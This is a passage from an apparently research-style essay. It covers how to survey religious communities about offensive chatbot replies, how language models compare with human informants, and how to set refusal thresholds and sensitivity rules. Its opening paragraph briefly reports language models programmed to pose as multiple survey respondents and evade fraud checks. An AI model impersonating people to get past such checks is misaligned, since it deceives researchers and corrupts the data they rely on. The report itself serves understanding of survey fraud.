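Informants who consult an AI model would have much the same effect as the campaigners. If ten people paste the questions into the same chatbot, their answers may share its mistakes as well as its knowledge, and their agreement would look like competence. The company would then be adjusting its model to match the chatbot's answers. Some respondents may themselves be AI models. Pew reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood programmed language models to take opt-in surveys under several identities, and the usual fraud checks didn't catch them.

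Stage one is small enough to conduct by interview, in person or by video, which avoids most of this. Forty half-hour interviews take about 20 hours, and the interviewer can also ask informants why they think a reply would offend people. Stage two is harder to protect, which is another reason to recruit randomly chosen people by post instead of volunteers.

### Protecting informants

In some countries, taking part could be dangerous. Pakistani law allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, and several countries treat leaving Islam as a crime. A survey that includes jokes about the Prophet could put interviewers and translators at risk as well as respondents. Respondents might be accused just for answering that a joke is inoffensive.

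The background questions can also put informants at risk. Someone who reports being raised Muslim and now having no religion has, in effect, admitted apostasy. Where apostasy is a crime, researchers should not record the two answers together, or keep names or contact details with either. They could describe a joke in general terms instead of printing it, and ask only about the community's reaction, which reveals less about the informant. Interviewing emigrants is safer, but people who have left a country may differ from those who stayed.

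Randomised response can protect people who answer about themselves. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads say that the joke doesn't offend them, whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 65% say they are not offended, about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share not offended is about 30%. Where blasphemy is punished, saying the joke doesn't offend is the dangerous answer, but someone who gives it may simply have got heads. Saying the joke does offend reveals the person's view, because only people who got tails can say it. With 385 people, the technique roughly doubles the margin of error, to between 9 and 10 points. It also offers little protection from a mob or a court that would punish people regardless of the coin, and where that is a risk, the right decision may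 be not to run the study.

Even in safer countries, a member of a strict congregation could lose friends or a job over an answer. Publishing the results can also harm the whole community, because a list of replies ranked by offensiveness is a guide to insulting it. Researchers could publish their methods and general results, and share the full items only with people who have a good reason to see them.

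### When to ask again

Norms can change quickly after a war, an attack on a place of worship or a public scandal, so a fixed schedule is not enough. A reasonable plan would be to repeat stage one every year with about ten of the original items and some new ones. Stage two could be repeated every two or three years, or sooner if there is a change in the answer key or in complaints about the model.

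When two surveys each have 385 people, their results can differ by about 7 points through chance alone, so a small change may mean nothing. A single year's result can also be misleading. Among people of non-Christian faiths, NatCen found that the proportion attending services weekly rose from 26% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, which looked like a recovery from the pandemic, then fell to 23% in 2025. The 2024 group had only 206 people, but chance in a simple random sample would rarely produce swings that large, so the mix of faiths or the weighting may also have contributed.

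Researchers should keep the wording and the survey method the same each time they repeat a study. Pew found that Americans report attending religious services far less often when they fill in a survey themselves than when they answer by phone. People may likewise claim more offence when speaking to an interviewer, so a company that moved its study from phone calls to a website could conclude that a community had become more tolerant when its members were only answering more honestly.

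## Extending the results with language models

A survey of a parish might cover 30 jokes and remarks, or a few hundred at most, but a chat model may write millions of replies about religion. A company could train a statistical model on the parish's ratings to predict how the parish would judge unrated replies. Or it could ask a language model to answer as a member of the parish would. The first method works moderately well on other subjects when it has enough ratings. The second is much cheaper, but language models have done worst at telling one community from another, which is the ability a sensitivity policy most needs.

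### Predicting answers to unrated items

In ordinary CCT, an answer key is a list of separate entries. If a parish dislikes nine jokes about the Virgin Mary, the key holds those nine answers and no prediction for a tenth joke. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, by Gürkan and Suchow, replaces the list with a formula based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained neural network produces to represent a text or picture, and similar items get similar lists. The answer that a group shares about an item is

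*T* = *φ*₁*ω*₁ + *φ*₂*ω*₂ + …,

where each *φ* is a number from the item's embedding and each *ω* is the weight that the group gives it. A joke has the same embedding for everyone, but each group has its own weights. The rest of the model follows Anders and colleagues' multi-key model, with its personal error levels and response biases.

In an invented example, each joke has only two scores, one for irreverence and one for crudeness, both from −1 to 1. A parish gives irreverence a weight of 2 and crudeness a weight of 1, while a secular group gives them weights of 0 and 1.5. A clean but irreverent joke that nobody has rated scores .8 for irreverence and −.4 for crudeness. Its predicted value is 1.6 − .4 = 1.2 for the parish and 0 − .6 = −.6 for the secular group, or 77 and 35 on a slider from 0 to 100.

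Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. Gürkan and Suchow's embeddings had 768 numbers per joke, but the model had only 112 jokes to learn from, so many sets of weights would have fitted the ratings perfectly. The model therefore starts with all weights near zero and moves them only as far as the ratings justify.

The model estimates the number of groups with a method called stick-breaking, in which the length of a stick represents all the informants. The model breaks off a random fraction for the first group, a random fraction of the remainder for the second, and so on. The later pieces soon become tiny, and groups with no informants are removed. The ratings determine how many groups are left, up to a maximum the researchers choose.

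Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 datasets, 33 of which concern people's first impressions of computer-generated faces. For most datasets, they held back about a fifth of the items and predicted the ratings of those items from the rest. The table shows the accuracy for a selection of datasets as *R*², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for.

| What people rated | Items | *R*² with one key | *R*² with several keys | Groups found |
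|---|---|---|---|---|
| How funny a joke is | 140 | .27 | .27 | 12 |
| How effective a leader someone is | 293 | .31 | .35 | 7 |
| How healthy a food is (lay raters) | 172 | .52 | .56 | 2 |
| How religious a face looks | 1,000 | .14 | .22 | 6 |
| The hair colour of a face | 1,000 | .60 | .64 | 5 |

Across all 40 datasets, *R*² averaged .41 with several keys and .33 with one. Plain CCT scored close to zero because it can only predict that a new item will resemble the average one. The typical error was .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. This error is for individual ratings, which contain some noise that no model could predict, so predictions of the shared answers may be more accurate.

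Of these subjects, jokes are the closest to offence, and the results for them are discouraging. The model sorted 5,000 people into 12 groups and predicted their joke ratings no better than a model that put everyone in one group.

The number of groups is also hard to interpret literally. It seems unlikely that people belong to five cultures with different shared beliefs about hair colour. When Gürkan and Suchow removed parts of the model in turn, the number of groups in the leadership data ranged from one, when they assumed that everyone stretches the rating scale equally, to ten, when they assumed that everyone is equally competent. Researchers studying offence should report how the number changes under different assumptions like these.

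Predicting new items also takes far more items than estimating a key does. The items in the leadership data were 293 people whom participants judged. With 10% of them, or about 29 people, *R*² was only .17, and it stopped improving at about 65%, or 190 people. Thirty replies may be enough to establish what a parish thinks of those 30, but they would be a poor basis for predicting what it would think of the next thousand. The company would need about 200 items per community. No informant would have to rate them all, because the model can handle missing ratings, and many people in the joke dataset had rated only some of the jokes.

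Two further problems could make the predictions worse in practice. The held-back items came from the same lists as the others, so the tests don't show how well a model trained on jokes about clergy would predict offense at replies about euthanasia. Embeddings may also miss what makes a reply offensive. The sample replies about never outgrowing the need for a parent and about Freud's view of religion might get similar embeddings, although only the first is likely to offend many believers. Gürkan and Suchow used word2vec and RoBERTa, which date from 2013 and 2019, and newer embeddings would probably separate such pairs better. A company could check this by including several such pairs in its survey and holding back one reply from each.

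### Language models as informants

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider rude, and they can predict average opinion in one country very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) took 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate 555 scenarios were, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, and asked four models to predict the average rating for each. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 98% of participants.

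The comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own ratings and did not try to predict anyone else's. A participant who knew the average perfectly but disagreed with it would have counted as inaccurate. Still, a CCT analysis of these data would have given the models very high competence scores.

The four models were also not independent informants, because when one misjudged a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from .29 to .60 and averaged about .49. At that level, averaging any number of models removes no more error than averaging about two independent ones.

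One of the shared mistakes was about reading in church. Americans rated it 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, but GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted ratings of 2.7 and 2.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants pictured people reading hymns or scripture, while the models' answers fit someone reading a novel during the service. A researcher who included many such models in an analysis would have taken their agreement as evidence that churchgoers disapprove of reading in church.

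### Matching a country's answer key

Pothugunta and Lalor used CCT to compare language models with people. They took 146 questions from the World Values Survey and asked ten models how someone from each of ten countries would answer. They worded the request in six ways, such as telling the model to consider people's experiences step by step or to play a citizen of the country. This gave 60 sets of answers per country. The models ranged from the small Phi-3 and Qwen 7B to GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B. All date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

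The researchers estimated one answer key from the people in each country and another from the models, then compared the two keys using two measures:

- **Consensus consistency** is the share of questions on which the two keys match, after rounding each answer to the nearest option on the scale.
- **Difference in variance** shows whether the models agree among themselves more than people do. It is the share of the variation that the first factor explains among the models, minus the same share among people.

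They classed the countries by ethnic diversity, with Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as multi-culture and Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands as single-culture.

| Subject | Countries | Answers that match | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | Multi-culture | 100% | +.17 |
| Religious values | Single-culture | 80% | +.18 |
| Ethical values | Multi-culture | 34% | −.10 |
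| Ethical values | Single-culture | 50% | −.22 |
| Science and technology | Multi-culture | 36% | +.20 |
| Science and technology | Single-culture | 48% | +.15 |

The score of 100% on religious values is less impressive than it looks. The World Values Survey asks several of its religious questions in yes-or-no form, such as whether people believe in God or hell, while most of its ethical questions use a ten-point scale, which makes a match much harder. Rounding also makes the measure crude, since answers of 1.6 and 2.4 count as a match but the closer pair of 2.4 and 2.6 does not. A model that correctly predicts that most Peruvians believe in God may still fail to predict which jokes about God would offend them.

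The ethical questions are closer to offence because they ask whether things such as divorce and homosexuality are ever justifiable. The models' answer key for these questions was wrong at least half the time, but the models also agreed less than people did, so a researcher would at least have noticed a problem. The results for science and technology are more worrying, because the models agreed more than people did on a key that was mostly wrong. A high eigenvalue ratio among language models is therefore not evidence that they have found a community's norm.

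The 60 sets of answers also agree partly because they came from only ten models, several of them from the same families, and a model will often give the same answer to six versions of a question. Pothugunta and Lalor do not present their results as a replacement for asking people.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models still underestimate how much cultures differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation across societies between the models' estimates and the real average ratings was only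 .23 to .33.

This is consistent with the good results for the United States, because a model can predict well that people everywhere dislike shouting at a funeral and still predict poorly who dislikes it most. A sensitivity policy depends more on the second prediction. In an invented example, a joke scores 4.4 out of 7 in a devout community and 2.2 in a secular one, and the company softens replies that score 4 or more. If a language model gets the average right but halves the difference between the communities, it will predict scores of 3.85 and 2.75, and the company will leave the joke as it is for both.

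The models did better on behaviour that people consider vulgar, such as kissing and flirting in public. They may therefore be more useful for crude jokes than for subtler offences, though the study included no blasphemy or mockery of belief. Asking in the local language helped a little. But none of the four models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, both mainly Muslim countries, in English or in Arabic. There is therefore little reason to trust them to predict how two mosques would differ in what they find offensive.

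Leaving the community out of the prompt doesn't produce a neutral answer either. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models rarely mention religion when they answer everyday ethical questions, so their default answers may also reflect a more secular view than many users hold.

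Giving a model more details about a person seems to help little. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), two small open models imitated respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the description contained only age, year of birth and gender, the models' country averages were unrelated to the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to .52, but adding education, income, politics and other details did not consistently improve the results. The models could hardly predict individual answers. Averaging the real results from neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than any of the prompts.

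Wang's models were small and old, and the descriptions did not include religion. A larger model might make better use of the details, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also found that simulated people's answers overlapped with those of their real counterparts only about 40% of the time. A prompt describing a 60-year-old Pakistani grandmother in Bradford may mostly produce whatever the model associates with "Muslim". Any company that tries this should compare the simulated answers with a simple alternative, such as the answers of the most similar community it has surveyed.

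### General reputation and particular events

Models may get a community's general character right and still misjudge its reaction to a particular reply. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested this on 207 Reddit communities that had discussed news about COVID-19 in 2020. They collected 9,947 popular comments on 2,166 articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a comment on each article under three conditions: with no information about the community, with its name, and with its name, its description of itself and a request for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments.

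Naming the community helped Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduce which communities were more negative overall and which varied more in tone. It helped much less with individual articles, where the share of comments with the right tone (positive, negative or neutral) rose from 59% to 63%. Choosing tones at random would have scored 40%. The most popular real comment scored 68%, which left little room for improvement, but the model gained less than half of the 9 points available.

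With the fullest prompts, both models were sarcastic about as often as people were, but often about the wrong news. About 22% of both the real comments and the models' comments were sarcastic, yet only 31% of the models' comments had a tone that matched any of the real reactions to the same article. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that a congregation would object to a third of all jokes about religion, but be wrong about which jokes.

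The benefits were also uneven. When Wen and colleagues added the community's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of 95 communities better and 75 worse. Compared with giving no information, the fullest prompt improved the match for 88 communities and worsened it for another 88. An average score would hide these differences, so a company should check the predictions for each community separately.

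### Finding the items that people should rate

Even if language models can't replace informants, they might help choose which items to show them. Saakyan and colleagues tested both uses. In their first experiment, they used four cultural quadrants, which group countries by their values. They asked four models whether most raters in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. They trained two of the models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on earlier ratings, and gave the other two, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of each quadrant's values.

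The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. Their baseline was the score for calling everything unsafe. The models beat this baseline on two datasets but not consistently on D3, the largest. For two of the quadrants in D3, no model clearly beat it. The researchers conclude that such models should not replace human raters from different cultures.

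In the second experiment, which was easier, Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa and Gemma to separate comments that only one quadrant considered unsafe, according to their sensitivity score, from comments that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma's F1 score was .72 and DeBERTa's was .71. Flagging every test comment would have scored .67, because half of them belonged to the first group. Gemma's improvement over that score was barely statistically significant, and DeBERTa's was not significant.

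Even a modest improvement could save raters' time. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are disputed and 900 are safe for everyone. A classifier catches 75% of the disputed comments and wrongly flags a third of the safe ones, which would give it an F1 score of .72 on a balanced test. It flags 375 comments, 75 of which are disputed. Raters who checked 375 comments at random would find about 38 disputed ones. Raters who checked only the flagged comments would find twice as many, but would miss the other 25.

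The classifiers also worked poorly on other datasets, so a company would first have to collect ratings of its own material. That material should include disputed items, because models trained to recognise disputed comments could also recognise clearly unsafe ones to some extent, but models trained only on clearly unsafe comments could not recognise disputed ones.

### Which tasks to hand over

A company can reasonably use language models to write variations on items that community members have suggested, such as the same joke with a different request or a different user. The models can also sort large numbers of replies by topic and find near-duplicates of items that people have already rated. Mistakes in these tasks do little harm, because informants will see the results and can reject a bad item.

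Predictions based on a community's own ratings are suitable for replies far from the policy line. If the line is at 4 and the errors follow a bell curve with a typical error of 1.2 points, a reply with a predicted score of 6 has about a 95% chance of belonging above the line. At a predicted score of 5, the chance falls to about 80%, so people should judge the reply. Before relying on the predictions, the company should test them on held-back ratings, covering whole topics as well as random items, and measure the error separately for each community. It should also have people rate a random sample of the replies that a classifier did not flag, because its misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

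The company should not use language models to estimate the answer key of a community it hasn't surveyed, to count how many members a reply would offend, or to decide whether a community has one norm or two. All three depend on differences between people that the tested models understate or misplace. Some of the stronger models released since these studies may do better. The company can test a new model by giving it the items from a finished survey and comparing its answers with the community's. It should first check that the survey results have not been published where the model could have learned them.

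## Turning the estimates into rules for a model

A finished survey gives a company an answer key for each community that has one and an estimate of how many members each reply would offend. The company still has to decide what the model should do. If a joke about a prophet scores 6 out of 7 for offensiveness among Muslims and 2 among people with no religion, the company could have the model refuse to tell it, tell it to anyone who asks, or treat the two audiences differently.

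### Sorting the items into four classes

The researchers first compare each community's answer for an item with the policy line, again 4 out of 7 in these examples. They should use the original scale so that differences in level between communities still count. An item counts as offensive in a community if its estimate reaches 4 in at least 90% of random half-samples of informants, and as acceptable if its estimate stays below 4 in at least 90% of them. All other items are unsettled, including every item in a community without an answer key.

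| Class | Default | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in every key | Answer | A user asks what Freud thought of religion, and the assistant explains. |
| Offensive in every key | Change the wording, or decline if nothing would be left | A user wants honest comments on a eulogy, and the draft reply sneers at the dead woman. The assistant should make the same comments without the sneer. |
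| Different between keys | Adapt to the user or deployment | A user asks how to comfort a bereaved friend. A church's assistant can suggest a prayer, but a general one should know more about the friend first. |
| No consensus within a community | Answer with context | A user asks whether a joke about a rabbi haggling with God would suit a synagogue dinner. The assistant explains that members would probably disagree, and why. |

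Declining is the default for only part of one class, the replies that everybody finds offensive. Even in that class, the model can usually supply what the user asked for in different words. An exception would be a request for a message mocking a colleague whose child has died, because the message's whole purpose is to be cruel.

Unsettled items need a check of the individual ratings, as well as the average, before they go into the last class. If half of a synagogue's members rate a joke 1 and the other half rate it 7, the average is 4, and a company that looked only at the average would think the joke mildly offensive to everyone. If nearly everyone rates it 4, the members agree, and softening the joke a little is a reasonable response.

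When one community finds an item offensive and another has no settled view, the company can follow the first community's norm in products for that community and add context elsewhere.

"Every key" can only mean every key that the study estimated. An error also becomes more likely as the company adds communities. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, four communities' verdicts on an item will all be right only 81% of the time.

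### How many offended people are enough

An answer key describes a norm, but a company also needs to decide how much personal offence justifies holding a reply back. Suppose a share *p* of the people who would see the reply would take offence, and the rest want it. Let *o* be the cost of offending one person and *w* the cost of withholding the reply from someone who wanted it. Giving the reply costs *p* × *o* per person on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*) × *w*. Holding back is cheaper when

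*p* × *o* > (1 − *p*) × *w*, or *p* > *w*/(*w* + *o*).

| Cost of offending, compared with withholding | Hold back when the share offended exceeds |
|---|---|
| One third as high | 75% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as high | 25% |
| Nine times as high | 10% |

Nobody can directly measure the harm of offending people or of withholding a reply, but researchers can ask informants how many people out of 10 a reply would have to offend before an assistant should withhold it. Someone who answers "four" treats offence as 1.5 times as harmful as withholding, since (1 − .4)/.4 = 1.5. Communities may give different answers, so the company will still have to choose a ratio, and it should publish its choice. Raising the ratio from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold for withholding from 33% to 20%, a bigger change than the sampling error in a survey of 385 people.

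No single ratio of *w* to *o* suits every reply, because withholding content harms users much more in some cases than in others. A user who asks how to comfort an atheist friend loses almost nothing if the assistant leaves out a remark about God. If *w* is a thirtieth of *o* in that case, the threshold is about 3%. The threshold rises to 75% if *w* is three times *o*, as it might be for a student who needs the case against God for an essay and would lose a great deal if the assistant refused to write it.

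Softer options also reduce the need for refusals. In an invented example, offending someone does three times as much harm as withholding a reply from someone who wanted it, and rewording the reply removes two thirds of the harm of offence. But everyone who wanted the original loses a fifth of *w* because the reworded reply is duller. Rewording is the least harmful option whenever the original would offend between 9% and 44% of people. If the company could only send the original or refuse, it would refuse whenever the original would offend more than 25%.

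The formula assumes that people either want a reply or take offence at it. Some do both, as many Hindus did in Ott and Schweizer's joke study, and counting them only as offended would lead to too many refusals.

The share of people offended should also be measured among those who will see the reply. If 40% of a city's Catholics dislike jokes about confession, but only 5% of those who ask an assistant for one do, a company that used the first figure would refuse nearly everyone who wanted the joke. Counting only the people who ask doesn't work for a joke about somebody else's religion that the user plans to post online, because members of that religion may see it.

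### Certainty about the key is a different number

The single-key model gives a probability that "offensive" is the right answer to each yes-or-no item. A company would be mistaken to compare this probability with its threshold. Suppose 30 informants, each with a competence of .5, split 18 to 12 in favour of "offensive". Each yes vote triples the odds and each no vote divides them by three. The 12 no votes cancel 12 of the yes votes, and the remaining six give odds of 3⁶, or 729 to 1. The model therefore gives "offensive" a probability of .999, even though 40% of the informants disagreed.

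The certainty depends on the difference between the two vote counts, not the proportions. If 300 informants split 153 to 147, the difference is still six and the certainty still .999, although the community is almost evenly divided. A company that declined whenever the certainty passed 95% would decline after a vote of 17 to 13.

A split of 153 to 147 should also make researchers doubt the model. Informants with a competence of .5 should give the community's answer 75% of the time, so about 225 of the 300 should have agreed. The item probably belongs in the class with no consensus. The certainty helps researchers decide whether they have asked enough people, but they need to base the threshold on the share of people who say that the reply offends them personally.

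### When answer keys conflict

The hardest decisions concern items on which the keys differ. There may be few of them (in the D3 dataset, about one comment in ten drew objections from only one of four groups of countries), but they are the ones communities will argue about. In an invented example, 60% of a company's users have no religion, 30% are Christian and 10% are Muslim. The table shows how many users in each group would find each of four replies offensive.

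| Reply | No religion | Christian | Muslim | All users | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a prophet | 5% | 20% | 90% | 18% | 38% |
| Essay arguing that God does not exist | 0% | 30% | 50% | 14% | 27% |
| Sermon against same-sex marriage | 50% | 20% | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| Unrequested remark that grief may lead an atheist to God | 40% | 5% | 5% | 26% | 17% |

Users asked for the first three replies. With a threshold of 25% for every rule except the simple majority, the company would get these results:

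| Rule | Joke | Essay | Sermon | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any community's veto | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Majority of all users | Give | Give | Give | Give |
| Weights by number of users | Give | Give | Hold back | Hold back |
| Equal weight for each community | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Give |
| Local versions | Hold back for Muslims | Hold back for Christians and Muslims | Hold back for people with no religion | Hold back for people with no religion |
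| User choice | Give on request | Give on request | Give on request | Depends on the user's settings |

A veto gives small communities the most protection. Muslims are only a tenth of the users here, but a veto lets them stop a joke that 90% of them find offensive. The same rule also stops the model from arguing against God or drafting a traditional sermon, so believers and unbelievers would each lose something important because the other side dislikes it. Communities that took offence most easily would have the most control, and the list of forbidden replies could only grow as the company surveyed more communities.

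Majority rule is simple, and it helps the company avoid accusations of choosing favourites. It might be acceptable if different communities won on different items. In this example, though, Muslims could never win a vote by themselves, even if a reply offended all of them.

Weights are a compromise, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have had something like them in mind when he said that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (quoted in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026). Well-chosen weights give a small community more influence than its size would, without giving it complete control. But the results depend heavily on the company's choice of weights. Switching from weighting communities by number of users to weighting them equally reverses the decision on three of the four replies.

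With equal weights, the result also depends on how the company divides people into communities. If it counts Catholics and Protestants as two communities with the same views, the average for the sermon falls from 27% to exactly 25%, and the model is allowed to write it even though nobody's opinion has changed.

The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to extracting moral principles from religions, telling ABC News that treating religion as a rule book fits scriptural faiths, in practice the Abrahamic ones, better than others. A survey of reactions to particular replies partly avoids this problem, because informants don't have to state principles. The company would still have to check that the survey includes items from less scriptural traditions.

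Local versions work well when a community has chosen the product. A mosque that sets up a study assistant can reasonably expect it not to joke about the Prophet. They work badly when the company guesses a user's religion from a country or a few earlier chats. Half of the Muslims in the example don't mind the essay against God, and a teenager with doubts may particularly want to read it. A government could also demand a "local version" that protects it from criticism.

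Letting users choose their own settings respects those differences within a community, because the model can still tell the joke to Muslims who enjoy it. But the person who chooses the settings may not be the person who gets hurt, and the company still needs a default for users who never change them.

A combination of rules seems better than any single rule. Operators and users should be able to choose stricter or looser settings for jokes and tone. For remarks that nobody requested, the company can use something close to a veto, because users lose so little when the model leaves them out. For jokes that users request, it can use the ordinary threshold and the likely audience. The essay and the sermon need different treatment, because they express positions that people have a strong interest in being able to argue.

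### What offends and what should be restricted

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument for ignoring offence in such cases. Mill held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He argued that in a country where the Muslim majority is sincerely disgusted by people eating pork, their disgust would not justify a ban, because people's personal tastes and conduct are not the public's business.

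Mill was also sceptical of allowing criticism only if it is polite. People tend to find any powerful argument against their beliefs offensive, so such a rule would exclude the best arguments along with the rude ones. He thought the law should not punish unfair or malicious debaters, but that public opinion could condemn them, whichever side they were on. If one had to choose, he added, there was more need to discourage offensive attacks on unbelief than on religion, because abuse from the more powerful side was more likely to frighten the other into silence. By the same reasoning, believers would need more protection than unbelievers in a strongly secular workplace today.

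The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Offense to Others* (1985) that preventing serious offence can be a good reason for a criminal prohibition, even if nobody suffers harm. Under this offence principle, lawmakers should consider how intense and lasting the offence is, how many people would feel it, how easily they could avoid it, and whether they accepted the risk. They should discount the reactions of unusually sensitive people. They should also weigh the offence against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it and to society, and consider whether it could happen elsewhere and whether it is done out of spite.

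The default can reasonably be stricter for a voice assistant in a shared kitchen or a chatbot on a classroom screen than for most chats, because people nearby can't easily avoid the output. They are like the riders in Feinberg's example of a bus where other passengers do one revolting thing after another, and the only escape is to get off and be late. Most chats are more like a book that the reader can close, particularly when the user asked for the reply.

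He also argued that an opinion's offensiveness alone, however great, never justifies suppressing it, though an abusive manner of expressing it sometimes might. This distinction between opinion and manner is the most useful one for a sensitivity policy, because a company can apply its threshold to wording, tone and gratuitous insult, and exempt sincere argument, factual information and religious teaching.

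International human-rights standards support much the same approach. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression and permits only limited restrictions. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In General Comment No. 34 (2011), the UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded that blasphemy laws are incompatible with it unless they meet the narrow conditions for incitement. The committee added that states may not punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN adopted in 2012, sets a high threshold for criminal incitement, based on context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of harm.

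European judges have been more willing to protect religious feelings. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But in *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), it allowed Austria to seize a film that mocked God, Jesus and Mary. The judges gave weight to the Catholic majority in Tyrol, where a cinema planned to show the film. Feinberg's test would probably have favoured the cinema, because it had described the film in advance and people could easily have avoided it. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the court upheld a fine for disparaging remarks about Muhammad.

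These standards bind states, and a company that declines to write a joke has not banned it, since the user can still write it. But a refusal by a model with hundreds of millions of users affects far more people than one editor's decision. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, recommended that internet companies base their content rules on human-rights law.

Some of the strongest replies on behalf of believers question whether this framework captures religious offence at all. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood, writing in 2009 about the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad, argued that many devout Muslims relate to the Prophet as a model whose conduct they try to make their own. Mocking him injures that relationship, somewhat as mocking a parent would, so it makes little sense to tell them that somebody has merely criticised their opinions. Mahmood doubted that the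 law could repair such an injury, but a company only choosing the tone of its model's replies has gentler tools.

During the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, the sociologist Tariq Modood argued that many British Muslims define themselves more by their religion than by their colour. Rules that protect people against racial insult but not religious insult therefore protect some minorities better than others. This is a good reason for a company not to treat contempt for Muslims as acceptable just because Islam is a set of beliefs.

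A third reply is that counting offended people misses the point because blasphemy, on a traditional view, wrongs God and would be just as wrong if nobody heard it. A survey could not settle whether this view is right, and no company could apply it to every faith at once. Traditional Muslim and Jewish views treat the Christian belief that Jesus is God as blasphemous, while Christians consider denying it a grave error, so a model that avoided everything blasphemous to anyone could not draft a sermon for a church or a mosque.

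The first two replies are strong reasons to avoid gratuitous mockery but much weaker reasons to avoid argument. For the invented replies, this means the model should write both the essay and the sermon, no matter how many people they offend, but without calling believers stupid or gay people disgusting. It should leave out the remark about grief, which hurts people and adds nothing the user asked for. Reasonable companies could still disagree about the joke.

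### How regulators turn public opinion into rules

Broadcasting and film regulators have surveyed the public about offence for decades, and their experience shows what a company can expect. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published its latest research in October 2026 as *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand*. For that report, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults about 183 words and phrases, with at least 1,000 people judging each one, and held 24 online focus groups and 10 in-depth interviews. The previous survey covered a similar number of words, 186, but had only 368 respondents, according to Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*.

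The main practical change is that each term now has two ratings, one for before the 9pm watershed and one for after. Before the watershed, British channels generally may not show material unsuitable for children. Having two ratings is a simple way to adapt a rule to the audience without asking anyone's religion. A company could similarly give a joke one rating for a school's AI assistant and another for a general-purpose one.

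Participants found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language, because swearing does not target a group. They were also generally more accepting of religious expressions used as exclamations than of language directed at religious groups, which fits the distinction between insulting a belief and insulting the people who hold it. Ofcom's researchers summarised how people judge offensive language in four questions: what was broadcast, how it was broadcast, who was saying it, and why. A chatbot's policy would need to address all four, although "who" is ambiguous when a user asks the chatbot to write in someone else's voice.

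Ofcom's figures are national, so they have the usual weakness of pooled answers. A community that makes up 6% of the population would supply about 60 of the 1,000 people who judged a term, so the margin of error for its answers would be about 13 points. The focus groups can help explain a minority's objections but can't measure how common those objections are.

Ofcom considers research of this kind in its decisions but does not treat it as decisive. When Ofcom released the previous round of research, its *Note to Broadcasters Offensive Language Research* (2021) said that the findings would not fundamentally change how it applies its rules. Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters Offensive Language Breaches* (2022) reports that, in seven cases published that year, Ofcom took account of its 2016 research because that was current when the programmes were broadcast. AI companies could similarly record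 which survey each version of a policy relies on.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which sets age ratings for films, connects its consultations more directly to its rules. According to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024), it spoke to 12,000 people across the UK in 2023 and published new guidelines the following March. People had become more worried about violence at every age rating. They were also concerned about sexual detail and nudity in films rated 12A or 12, but slightly more relaxed about cannabis, according to The Christian Institute's *BBFC to safeguard kids from sex, violence and swearing*. The guidelines moved in the same directions. The Christian Institute, a campaign group, also notes that the BBFC was criticised in 2021 for its treatment of blasphemy, so a religious minority can still object to the result of a large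 consultation.

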